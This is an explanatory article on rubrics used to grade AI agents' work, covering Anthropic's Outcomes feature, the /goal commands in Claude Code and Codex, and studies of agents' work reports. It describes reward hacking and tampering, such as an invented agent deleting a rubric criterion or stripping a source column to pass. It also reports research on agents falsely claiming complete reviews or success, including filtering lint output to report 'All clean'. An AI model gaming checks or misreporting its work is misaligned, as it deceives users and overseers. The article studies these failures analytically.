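# Outcome rubrics for AI agents: who defines success and how the criteria can be gamed

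## What an outcome rubric is and what can go wrong with one

An outcome rubric is a written list of criteria for deciding whether an AI agent's finished work counts as a success. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a folder of files or a program that runs code. The work it delivers at the end, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a change to a piece of software, is called the artifact. A grader, usually another language model, reads the artifact, marks each criterion as met or not met and turns the marks into a score. In most set-ups, people don't review every attempt.

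Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark work that has no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists four requirements. The criteria should be explicit and clearly related to each other, a grader should be able to judge each one on its own, and a second grader should be able to repeat the judgement. Agents also often produce work that has no answer key, such as a market report, which can't be checked by running tests as a program can.

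### The parties

The person who wants the work done often writes the criteria that the grader applies to the agent's work. In Anthropic's Outcomes, for example, the user supplies the rubric. But a hired professional, the company that sells the agent or the maintainer of a test suite can also write the criteria, which then reflect someone else's idea of what the user needs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that the people closest to the product's requirements and users define success, and names product managers, customer success managers and salespeople. That is sensible advice for a firm testing its own product, though none of those people is the customer.

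Models also write criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. A third model graded answers against these criteria, and a fourth learned from the grades. In POP, a training method described by Chen and colleagues, the same model poses the task, solves it and checks the solution. The survey cites RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers on which graders judged 27% more accurately on average with human-written criteria than with model-written ones. RubricBench consists of cases deliberately chosen to be hard, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks.

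### Results, steps and other ways of judging

An outcome rubric is a set of criteria for judging the result of an agent's work. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the world when it stops. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Anthropic prefers to grade what the agent produced because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee, and a check on the exact order of tool calls would mark those approaches as failures.

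A rubric may also need to cover the agent's steps, because an agent can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning or get a correct price list by breaking into a competitor's computer. An agent that did the latter would pass a rubric that covers only the list. *RUBAS* (2026), a training method for agent safety, therefore applies its criteria to all of the agent's actions, including whether it called the right tool and avoided giving that tool unsafe instructions.

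A grader could also skip the criteria and give one overall mark. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading, calls this a holistic rubric, as opposed to an analytic one, which scores each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues tested what the criteria add by training models on different kinds of grades and then evaluating them on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria. A model trained on a plain 1-to-10 mark scored 23.9%, while one whose grader had a rubric scored 32.0%. With a reference answer but no rubric for the grader, the model scored 31.7%; with a rubric that a model had written from the reference answer, it scored 35.9%. The criteria therefore helped both with and without reference answers, although much of the gap between 23.9% and 35.9% comes from the reference answers. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may favour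 models trained on them. In all these rubric runs, the grader read the criteria and then gave a single mark, so the gain does not depend on adding up separate verdicts.

The other alternative is to compare two outputs and ask which is better. On legal tasks this can work far better than a rubric. In JudgmentBench, another study that Chen and colleagues cite, the ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the true order of quality, while the ranking from rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150. But a comparison shows only which output is better, and both may be bad, so someone who must accept or reject a single report still needs a standard to judge it against.

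### The weighted score

The basic formula, which Gunjal and colleagues use for their separately marked rubrics, is a weighted average:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wₖ is the weight the author gives criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so a rubric with seven criteria and one with twenty give comparable scores. A software test is a rubric with one criterion, which has a weight of 1.

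Scoring schemes vary. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for faults, and the artifact earns those points when the fault is absent. In a plain weighted average, high scores on some criteria can offset a serious failure on another. *RUBAS* addresses this with strict criteria, where breaking one gives its whole group of criteria a penalty score. Someone must also decide what score is enough. According to Anthropic, the usual choices are a threshold for the total, a requirement that every check passes, or a mixture.

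### An invented example

In an invented example, a shop owner asks an agent for a report on what three rival shops charge for twenty products. She writes three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's mark | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a price for every product at every shop | 5 | met | met |
| Names the cheapest shop for each product, delivery included | 3 | met | not met |
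| Is no longer than two pages | 2 | not met | not met |

The report names the cheapest shop for each product but ignores delivery charges, and it is four pages long. The grader overlooks the missing charges and gives the report (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8, but the correct score is 5 / 10 = 0.5. If the owner accepts any score above 0.7, she accepts a report that fails by her own criteria.

The second row is a false pass, a criterion that the grader marks as met although it is not. A score of 0.5 is still too high, because the agent made up some of the sixty prices when it could not find them, and no criterion covers that. The rubric is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something its author cares about, so a bad result can satisfy every item. A more careful grader would have caught the missing delivery charges but would not have lowered the score for the invented prices. If the agent had added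 the delivery charges and kept to two pages, even a flawless grader would have awarded 1.0.

Mahmoud and colleagues test for these two faults separately. They find false passes by giving the same answers and criteria to stronger graders and checking where the marks differ. To find what a rubric leaves out, they have strong graders judge once with the rubric and once without it. Some incompleteness may be unavoidable. Chen and colleagues report a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible goal that the list does not predict at all. The proof shows only that such a goal exists, so a shop owner with one goal in mind may still write a list that serves her well.

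The two faults can be hard to tell apart. One could argue that "a price" in the first row obviously means a real price, in which case the rubric was fine and the grader made a second mistake. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, attribute much of the trouble to the ambiguity of criteria written in ordinary language, which tend to name what to evaluate without saying how. An output can then satisfy a criterion's wording but not its intent, for example by stating that its author has ensured safety. Shan and Shao present this as a synthesis of other people's work, not as an experimental finding. Anthropic suggests testing a task and its criteria by asking whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

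Bad criteria can also fail good work. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though by Anthropic's account the user got a better solution than the expected one. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher corrected several faults and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up. One fault was a grader that rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991….

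An agent can also raise its score by changing the scoring instead of the report. Suppose the agent can write to the folder that holds the rubric, and it deletes the page limit. The total weight falls to 8, and the same four-page report with the same marks now earns 8 / 8 = 1.0. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such interference with the process that produces the score "reward tampering". Rewriting the tests meant to check a program is another example. These cases need a different remedy from the others. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a flawed scoring rule requires changing what the agent gets credit for, whereas a hole in the environment requires repairing the environment. Here, the shop owner would need to lock the folder.

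### Proxies and reward hacking

A rubric score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Better reports tend to get higher scores as long as nobody is working to raise the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong pressure on the score pushes a model towards unusual outputs on which the measure was never reliable.

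The result is reward hacking, where the score goes up but the work fails to achieve, or even harms, what the score was meant to measure. An agent may do this without intending to cheat, simply by following the criteria. A false pass can also be just a grading mistake, but it becomes reward hacking once something steers the work towards it.

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some behavior A above another behavior B while the true goal ranks B above A. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If she gives points only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone (1 point) beats cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), though she would prefer the two rooms. If she gives points for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy never reverses her preferences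 in this way. In this example, an omission does no harm as long as the forgotten items together matter no more than any single item on the list. The shop owner's rubric fails that test, since true prices matter more to her than anything she wrote down.

Equal weights can also reward the wrong choice. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the rubric gives one point for each room, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic and bedroom than by cleaning the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

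If every possible behaviour is open to the agent, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same score. Failing this condition means only that some change in behaviour would raise the proxy score while serving the true goal worse, and an agent may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative, and they cite experiments with deliberately imperfect proxies in which hacking appeared in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower test, which counts optimised behaviour as hacking only if it is worse, by the true goal, than the behaviour the process started from. A revision that raises the price report's score while leaving the report exactly as useful as before would be reward hacking in the broad sense but not under this test.

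### Revision and training

A weak rubric may do little damage if a grader applies it only once, to work that nobody tailored to it. Two kinds of pressure expose its flaws.

One is revision within a single task. The agent submits a draft, the grader returns its marks, and the agent revises and resubmits until the score is high enough or it runs out of rounds. The model itself does not change. In the invented case, the grader marks the report down only for length, so the agent removes the column that gave a source for each price. The blanks in that column beside the made-up figures were the owner's only clue that something was wrong. Without the column, the report fits on two pages and scores 1.0. When the agent judges its own work in such a loop, its verdict that the task is complete is also a proxy. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) makes this argument about long-running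 agents and observes that research on reward hacking has mostly dealt with training.

Reinforcement learning, the other source of pressure, adjusts the model so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question in a large collection, graded all of them and updated the model on the grades. If the grader regularly passes price comparisons that ignore delivery, this training makes the model produce them habitually, including for users who never saw the rubric. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the score and performance on the true goal improve together for a while, after which performance on the true goal collapses while the score keeps rising. The owner can throw away a spoiled draft, but a habit from training stays in the model until further training removes it. Mahmoud and colleagues have measured how such habits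 grow.

To tell whether a score still reflects the quality of the work, evaluators need a judgement of quality that does not come from the rubric. They get it from human review, in which people who did not produce the work check it and are free to object to faults that no criterion names.

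## A rubric written by the user: Anthropic's Outcomes

Outcomes is a feature of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's own infrastructure. A developer describes a task and writes a rubric for it. An agent does the task, and a second model grades the result and sends it back until it passes or the agent runs out of attempts. This is close to the shop owner's arrangement, because whoever wants the work also decides what counts as success.

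Anthropic offered Outcomes as a research preview in April 2026 and opened it to developers generally as a public beta in May, most likely on 6 May. Noqta's *Anthropic Teaches Claude Agents to Dream* (2026), published on 7 May, places the launch at Anthropic's developer conference the day before, and Tarre's *Anthropic adds dreaming & multiagent tools for Claude* (2026) reported it on 8 May. Anthropic's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), is now dated 19 May, but both reports predate that.

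### How a run works

The developer starts a run by sending one message that contains a description of the work and a rubric. The sample task in Anthropic's documentation, *Define outcomes*, is to build a spreadsheet that values the retailer Costco from its expected future cash flows. The sample rubric has twelve criteria, including that the spreadsheet projects revenue at least five years ahead and that the long-run growth rate does not exceed that of the whole economy. The developer can paste the rubric into the message or upload it as a file to reuse in later runs.

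The agent starts as soon as the message arrives. According to *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site, the agent reads the description and the grader reads the rubric. A developer can also put the rubric in the agent's instructions to help the agent meet the requirements. Otherwise the agent learns about the stricter ones only when a draft fails them.

When the agent finishes a draft, the platform creates a grader with the same model and tools as the agent, so the grader can open files and fetch web pages to check the draft's claims. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), which contains the rubric and the draft but none of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic separates the two so that the choices the agent made while producing the draft don't influence the grader. Because they share a model, the grader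 may still overrate the draft through self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output.

The grader gives a verdict on each criterion and explains what failed. Outcomes does not combine the verdicts into a weighted average like the one described earlier. If the grader finds any criterion unmet, the platform passes the explanation to the agent, which revises the artifact. A new grader with no memory of the previous round then checks the whole artifact again. The developer can read the explanation but not the grader's reasoning, because the platform shows only that the grader is working.

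By default the loop allows three iterations, and the developer can raise the limit to 20. Each evaluation ends with one of five results.

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The grader found every criterion met | The session goes idle |
| `needs_revision` | The grader found something unmet | The agent revises and a new grader checks the work |
| `max_iterations_reached` | The agent has used up its attempts | The agent gets one closing turn, with no further grading |
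| `failed` | The rubric does not fit the work | The session goes idle |
| `interrupted` | The developer stopped the run | The developer can set a new outcome |

A run can end as `failed` even if the work is good, for instance when the description asks for an answer in the chat but the rubric covers a file. If the work never meets the rubric, the run ends as `max_iterations_reached`, and the developer still receives the last version. Afterwards the session becomes an ordinary conversation, in which the developer can ask for changes or set another outcome.

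### Anthropic's advice on writing criteria

A grader left to itself tends to approve whatever the agent submits. Nowicki and Bhat call this the default failure mode, and much of their advice is about preventing it. Their example concerns demand charges, the part of an electricity bill that depends on a customer's peak power use. If a criterion only says that a brief must cover demand charges, the grader can skim the brief, find a paragraph on the subject and approve it without opening any sources. Most first drafts pass this way, so the agent never revises. Nowicki and Bhat suggest telling the grader to find the section and confirm that it gives a number, either a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs.

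Anthropic gives similar advice in the documentation: "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" is a usable criterion, while "The data looks good" is not. The documentation's own sample rubric does not always follow this advice. For the Costco spreadsheet, it requires growth assumptions to be "reasonable" and any departure from historical margins to be "justified". Both words are vague enough to give a lenient grader plenty of room to approve the work.

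Nowicki and Bhat also want the grader to produce evidence before it passes anything, such as a page it fetched, a formula it traced or a line in a file. They argue that the grader should err on the side of strictness, because an overly strict grader adds one more round, while an overly lenient one ends the loop with the bad version still in place. Another round is inexpensive. Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026) lists the price as the normal charge for the text the model reads and writes, plus $0.08 per hour of running time.

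An unjustified objection can harm the work, contrary to what this argument assumes. In Nowicki and Bhat's rubric for their own demonstration, a source counts as dead if the website blocks automated visitors or requires a login, and the grader may not look for a copy elsewhere. An agent that has cited the best available source may have to replace it with a worse one that is easier to fetch. A strict grader can also require something the agent can't supply, and then every extra round is wasted. Nowicki and Bhat acknowledge this second problem and treat the same complaint recurring across rounds as its symptom.

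The ban on copies is an example of another piece of their advice, which is to anticipate the agent's shortcuts. Without it, they warn, an agent whose source has gone offline will link to a site that has scraped the text, and the grader will accept the link. They also advise against prescribing the steps of a check. If a criterion names a particular command and that command isn't available, the check may simply never happen, and nobody gets a warning. (Their own rubric does name a tool for fetching pages, though it is one they had given to the agent.)

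A rubric should also tell the grader what to ignore. Otherwise the grader raises points of style, problems that existed before the agent started, and matters outside the task, and the agent spends its rounds on them. Because the agent has only the grader's explanation to work from, Nowicki and Bhat recommend a set format for it, with a one-line score followed by one bullet for each failure.

For people who don't know where to start, Anthropic suggests showing Claude a known-good example of the work, asking what makes it good and turning the answer into criteria. The company says this often works better than starting from nothing but publishes no data. The training results of Gunjal and colleagues are consistent with this, since their models did better with criteria that a model had derived from reference answers. But one example contains only the problems that came up that time. If the shop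 owner hands over last year's price report, and all three shops delivered free last year, the criteria probably won't mention delivery.

### The brief on electric-vehicle charging

Nowicki and Bhat publish a complete run. They asked an agent, by default Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a seven-topic brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The agent's standing instructions were to write one-page briefs, cite every factual claim and use no more than six sources, each with an exact quotation of up to 25 words.

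The rubric was much more specific than the task. For the topic "named-operator economics", the brief had to give a particular charging company's net income or loss from its most recent 10-K or 10-Q, the annual and quarterly reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The citation had to lead to the filing itself, not a press release or news article. The grader also had to fetch every cited page, find the quotation on it and check that the quotation supported the claim. The limit was five iterations.

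| Version | Topics passed | The grader's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 of 7 | No figure for demand charges; the loss of the operator EVgo cited to a news site |
| First revision | 6 of 7 | EVgo's loss cited to a press release |
| Second revision | 7 of 7 | None |

The run took 12 minutes and 56 seconds and ended as `satisfied`.

The loop improved the brief. The agent added a price of $20 per kilowatt for demand charges and replaced a news article with a primary source. Nowicki and Bhat highlight the grader's rejection of the first revision. The agent had found a page on the SEC's website, which would have satisfied the task as described, but the page was a press release that EVgo had attached to another kind of filing. They say the grader recognised this from the web address. In its explanation, the grader also mentioned that the brief labelled the source "8-K EX-99.1", the code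 for such an attachment. That label made the mistake easier to spot.

The agent can still influence the grader through the artifact, so they go too far when they say that a separate context window means the agent can't talk the grader into anything. The grader doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but the agent wrote the whole artifact, including the descriptions of its sources. The label was honest here and helped the grader, but a wrong one could have misled it.

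The grader also ignored part of the rubric, which was about a page long. Its feedback was supposed to begin with a line giving the two scores and then list the failures as bullets, but in all three rounds the grader wrote a paragraph of prose. The agent understood the feedback anyway.

### Was the last verdict right?

The final brief lists EVgo's net loss as $126.7 million, a figure from the company's 10-K for fiscal 2024. The run began at 01:10 UTC on 6 May 2026 (the evening of 5 May in the United States). By then EVgo had published two newer reports that the agent could have used.

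| Report | Period | Filing date | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-K | 2024 | 6 March 2025 | $126.7 million |
| 10-K | 2025 | 9 March 2026 | $95.4 million |
| 10-Q | First quarter of 2026 | 5 May 2026 | $37.0 million |

The date of the 2024 report comes from the exhibit list in EVgo's *Form 10-K* for 2025, where the links contain the same filing number as the link in the brief. EVgo's executives signed the 2025 report on 6 March 2026, and a copy on Boardroom Alpha, *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), gives 9 March as the filing date. The annual losses come from the full-year results that EVgo (2026) published in March. The quarterly loss and the date of the 10-Q come from the first-quarter results, which EVgo (2026) released on 5 May.

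One could excuse the agent for missing the 10-Q, which came out on the day of the run, but the 2025 annual report had been public for eight weeks. The phrase "most recent 10-K or 10-Q" could mean the newest report overall or the newest of its type. The 2024 report is neither, so this was a false pass.

The error would also give readers of the brief a gloomier picture of whether fast charging can be profitable. The brief uses an older figure than the rubric required, and the loss it reports is about a third larger than the one for 2025, when EVgo increased its revenue by 50%.

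The draft used a loss from the first quarter of 2024, which was already two years old, but the grader objected only to the news site. None of the grader's three explanations mentions how recent the report is. The criterion combined several requirements, and the grader seems to have checked the type of source closely but not its date. Nowicki and Bhat could have followed Anthropic's own advice by making the date a separate criterion and telling the grader to open EVgo's list of filings and state the date of the newest one. They don't comment on the year either, and they present the last round as a success.

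The same citation contains a second false pass, which a reader can spot without knowing EVgo's filings. The quotation meant to support the loss is a table heading that names the statement and the two years it covers but doesn't give the loss. Under the rubric, a quotation that is merely tangential to the claim counts as unsupported, yet the grader accepted all six. The linked page is EVgo's income statement, so a reader can presumably find the number there, but the quotation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

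The revision may have caused this fault. The grader had reported that every quotation in the previous version supported its claim, including the one from the press release. A press release states the loss in sentences, while the page the agent switched to is a bare table. If the grader was right about the earlier quotation, the agent switched to a better source but a worse quotation, and the next grader could not compare the two because it had no memory of the earlier version.

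The rubric was also incomplete. It has no criterion for length, although the agent was told to write one page and the brief, at about 8,000 characters with its sources, probably fills two. It requires a check of every listed source but not of every figure. The rubric specifically required two numbers, the $20 demand charge and the level of use at which a station breaks even, but neither appears in any of the six quotations. Both may well be on the cited pages, but the grader could pass the brief without confirming that.

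One run can't show how often such mistakes happen, and Nowicki and Bhat say that other runs will probably turn out differently. But they chose this run as a demonstration, with a detailed rubric and a grader that checked sources on the web. Ordinary users may well write looser criteria. The loop also stopped before it reached its limit, so the agent lost a chance to correct the brief because of the false passes, which is consistent with the warning about lenient graders.

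### The claimed gains and two customers

In its announcement, Anthropic says that agents using Outcomes completed more tasks than agents in a standard prompting loop. The difference was up to 10 points, and was largest on the hardest problems. The company also reports improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. All these figures come from its internal tests.

The reported gains are hard to interpret because the announcement omits the number of tasks, the models, the success rate without Outcomes, the number of revisions and what a standard prompting loop involves. The percentages are also ambiguous. If 60% of Word documents succeeded before, an improvement of 8.4% could mean 68.4% or about 65%. A loop with several drafts and rounds of grading uses more computation than a single attempt, so some of the gain might come from the extra computation and not from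 the rubric.

The most important missing detail is who decided whether a task had succeeded. If success meant passing the same rubric the agent had revised against, some improvement was almost guaranteed, and a brief like the one on charging would count as a success. The result would be much stronger evidence if people who had not seen the rubric judged the finished files.

It is also uncertain whether the 10-point gain came from Outcomes alone. In April, Help Net Security reported that Managed Agents as a whole gained up to 10 points over standard prompting loops in tests focused on generating structured files, again with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The two claims are worded so similarly that they may refer to the same tests, in which case other parts of the service could be responsible for some of the gain.

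Anthropic names two customers that use Outcomes. Spiral, a writing tool from the company Every, scores each draft against Every's editorial principles and the voice of the person who asked for it, and returns only drafts that pass. Here the "user" who defines success is mostly Every, while the person who asked for the draft contributes a record of how they write. Wisedocs has built an agent that checks document quality, and the company grades each of the agent's reviews against its own guidelines. According to the announcement, reviews now run 50% faster and remain in line with the team's standards, but it gives no figure for how many errors the reviews miss.

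### Criteria that change once people see results

Outcomes is based on the idea that people know what they want before the work begins. Nowicki and Bhat observe that someone who corrects an agent by hand reads a draft, spots a fault and asks again. They claim that most of this feedback is something "you could have written down before the agent started".

Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, give a reason to doubt this. They built EvalGen, a tool for automatically checking a language model's output. EvalGen helps the user come up with criteria, then writes several possible checks for them, as short programs or as instructions for a grader. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs by hand, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

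Shankar and colleagues identified a problem they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance. The researchers conclude that this raises serious questions for any method that treats the criteria as independent of the outputs. Developers use such a method when they finish a rubric before the agent starts.

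The charging brief shows how this can happen. The rubric had rules for dead links, altered quotations and press releases. Hardly anyone would think to forbid quoting a table heading until an agent had done it. The general rule about supporting the claim did cover the case, but the grader needed something more explicit, and the people who wrote the rubric could have learned that only from the finished brief.

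This matters more when the user is new to the kind of work. A company that orders the same kind of financial model every week has probably seen most of the ways it can go wrong, but someone commissioning a first brief on an unfamiliar subject has not. Nowicki and Bhat partly concede the point when they say that Outcomes suits cases where the developer can write down what good work looks like.

A developer can read the result, add the missing criterion to the rubric and run the task again. Outcomes makes this easy by letting the developer interrupt a run and set a new outcome, and the session keeps the history of the old one. Nowicki and Bhat recommend keeping the rubric in a file that colleagues can review like code. Starting from a known-good example also helps, because it gives the developer something to react to before the first run.

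This is a good answer for recurring work, as long as somebody reads the results. But Anthropic promotes Outcomes as a way to get good work without a person reviewing each attempt, and a developer who sees `satisfied` has little reason to look further. To find missing criteria, the developer would have to read some of the work that passed, because a fault that no criterion covers does not cause work to fail. EvalGen makes this reading part of the process by asking for grades on a sample. The Outcomes documentation describes no step in which developers compare the grader's verdicts with their own.

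Revising the rubric also changes what a pass means. If Wisedocs tightened its guidelines in June, a review that passed in May might fail under the new version, so a falling pass rate would not show that the agent had got worse. To compare the two months, the company would have to regrade the May reviews under the new guidelines. A task that happens only once has no later run to benefit from a better rubric, so the developer has to check the finished work for faults the rubric doesn't mention.

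## A one-sentence completion condition: the /goal command in Claude Code and Codex

Instead of writing a page-long rubric, a developer can give a coding agent a one-sentence completion condition. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, both have a `/goal` command for this. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* gives the example "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". (A lint step runs a program that scans code for style faults and likely errors.) This condition is a rubric with two criteria, and the agent works until a model decides that the code satisfies both.

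### Claude Code's loop

The condition also serves as the instruction, so Claude starts work as soon as the developer enters it. Normally, Claude returns control to the developer at the end of a turn, which may include many edits and commands. While a goal is active, Claude Code instead sends the condition and the conversation so far to a grader, by default a small, fast model from Anthropic's Haiku line.

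The grader gives a verdict and a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. A verdict of "met" ends the loop and records the goal as achieved, while "impossible" ends it and records a failure. Some errors also clear the goal, such as an exhausted credit balance or a failed login. After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, the goal stays in place, and recent versions of Claude Code retry up to three times before pausing. Claude Code also stops the loop if Claude keeps answering the grader for several turns without using any tools.

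To limit a run, the developer adds a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, and the grader judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached the limit. Read literally, this condition is true after 20 turns even if the tests still fail, so a developer should read the grader's reason before relying on the word "achieved". In Outcomes, the platform counts the attempts and has a separate result for running out of them.

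### What the grader can see

Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns developers that this grader only examines the transcript and doesn't assess whether the work is good. Anthropic confirms the first point, saying that the grader doesn't run commands or open files and judges only what Claude has already brought into the conversation.

The transcript contains command output as well as the agent's own account. When Claude runs the tests, the grader reads the results written by the test program. The grader can also see steps that left no obvious trace in the finished files, such as the deletion of a test. But Claude chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to print.

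*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. An agent ran Biome, a lint program, through a filter that kept only lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error, because Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. If the condition had been "the lint step is clean", a grader with only the transcript would have seen a real command and real output with no error in it. A grader with tools, like the one in Outcomes, could have rerun Biome without the filter.

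In another of their cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request (a request to merge a set of changes) it was supposed to update tracked a contributor's copy of the repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. To catch this from the transcript, a grader would have had to know which copy the pull request tracked.

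Anthropic therefore advises developers to write a condition that Claude's output can demonstrate. This works well for tests, but for a requirement like "the error messages make sense to a new customer", the grader would have little evidence besides Claude's opinion.

### Codex marks its own goals complete

OpenAI's version appeared in Codex 0.128.0. Willison (2026) noted the release on 30 April in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. OpenAI made the command generally available on 21 May, according to gihyo.jp (2026).

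In Codex, the agent that does the work also declares the goal reached. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model can start a goal and mark it complete, while only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), a third-party reading of the code, describes the same division and reports that the model's tool for updating a goal accepts only the value "complete". Codex can also stop because it has used up its budget, but OpenAI does not count this as completing the goal.

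Before it marks a goal complete, the model has to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the built-in prompt requires a checklist linking each requirement to evidence, and that it forbids the model to accept passing tests as proof if the objective requires more than that. OpenAI's guide says that a model's belief that it is probably done is not enough. Yet OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that they don't need to monitor Codex and that it stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", so the model's own confidence still ends the run.

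Codex can open the files and rerun the tests before it decides whether the goal is met, but it is judging work it has just spent hours on. Claude Code uses a fresh model, but that model can't inspect the work directly. Neither company's documentation gives an error rate for the verdicts.

Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used the Codex version to look for bugs in open-source software, in a joint project with OpenAI. They report in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when they explicitly asked it to read everything. They built a tool, aicov, that records which lines Codex has read, so they no longer had to rely on Codex's own account of what it had read.

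### How often agents misreport their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured the same habit in twelve models. The researchers set five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted defects in the files. Each set of files fit in the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output, then compared the record of files read with the agent's final report. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread.

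| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, agents misled users, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was partial. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. These rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for an ordinary bug fix.

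Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Some of these claims may be minor, so a faulty report does not necessarily mean the task was faulty. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Misreporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. The figure leaves out false reports that the developer believed.

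Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked only at failed tasks in simulated customer-service conversations, where a database shows whether the agent made the booking or refund. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may explain the difference, though a single domain with such checking isn't enough to establish this.

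He also asked five models to spot the false successes by reading the transcripts, which is close to what the `/goal` grader does. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No model scored above 0.65 with any of his prompts, even when given the full task specification. The models rated the agent as more likely to have finished when it closed with confident language, whatever the database showed.

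Those graders included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old. Yang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-6 Astra. When they gave it the record of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.71% of them. A detector built on the same model, which checks for the kinds of misreporting they had catalogued, caught 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms. So a grader that reads only transcripts can do well if it is a strong model and looks for particular faults. The default `/goal` grader is a small model, though the developer can choose another. Yang and colleagues also left out claims that the record could not settle, so their scores don't cover claims that depend on evidence the agent never collected.

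A person who reads only the agent's reports has less information than either kind of grader. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how many questions about the state of 37 coding tasks a reader could answer. Readers correctly answered 52.0% of the questions from the reports alone, 73.6% from the full terminal output, and 92.7% from everything the agent had in its context. Claude Code's grader gets the conversation, so it has an advantage over a developer who reads only the closing message.

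### Mistakes, unchecked claims and knowing falsehoods

These studies count several kinds of false report together. One kind is an honest mistake, where the agent misreads evidence it has looked at. For example, an agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added 4 and the directory listing showed 10.

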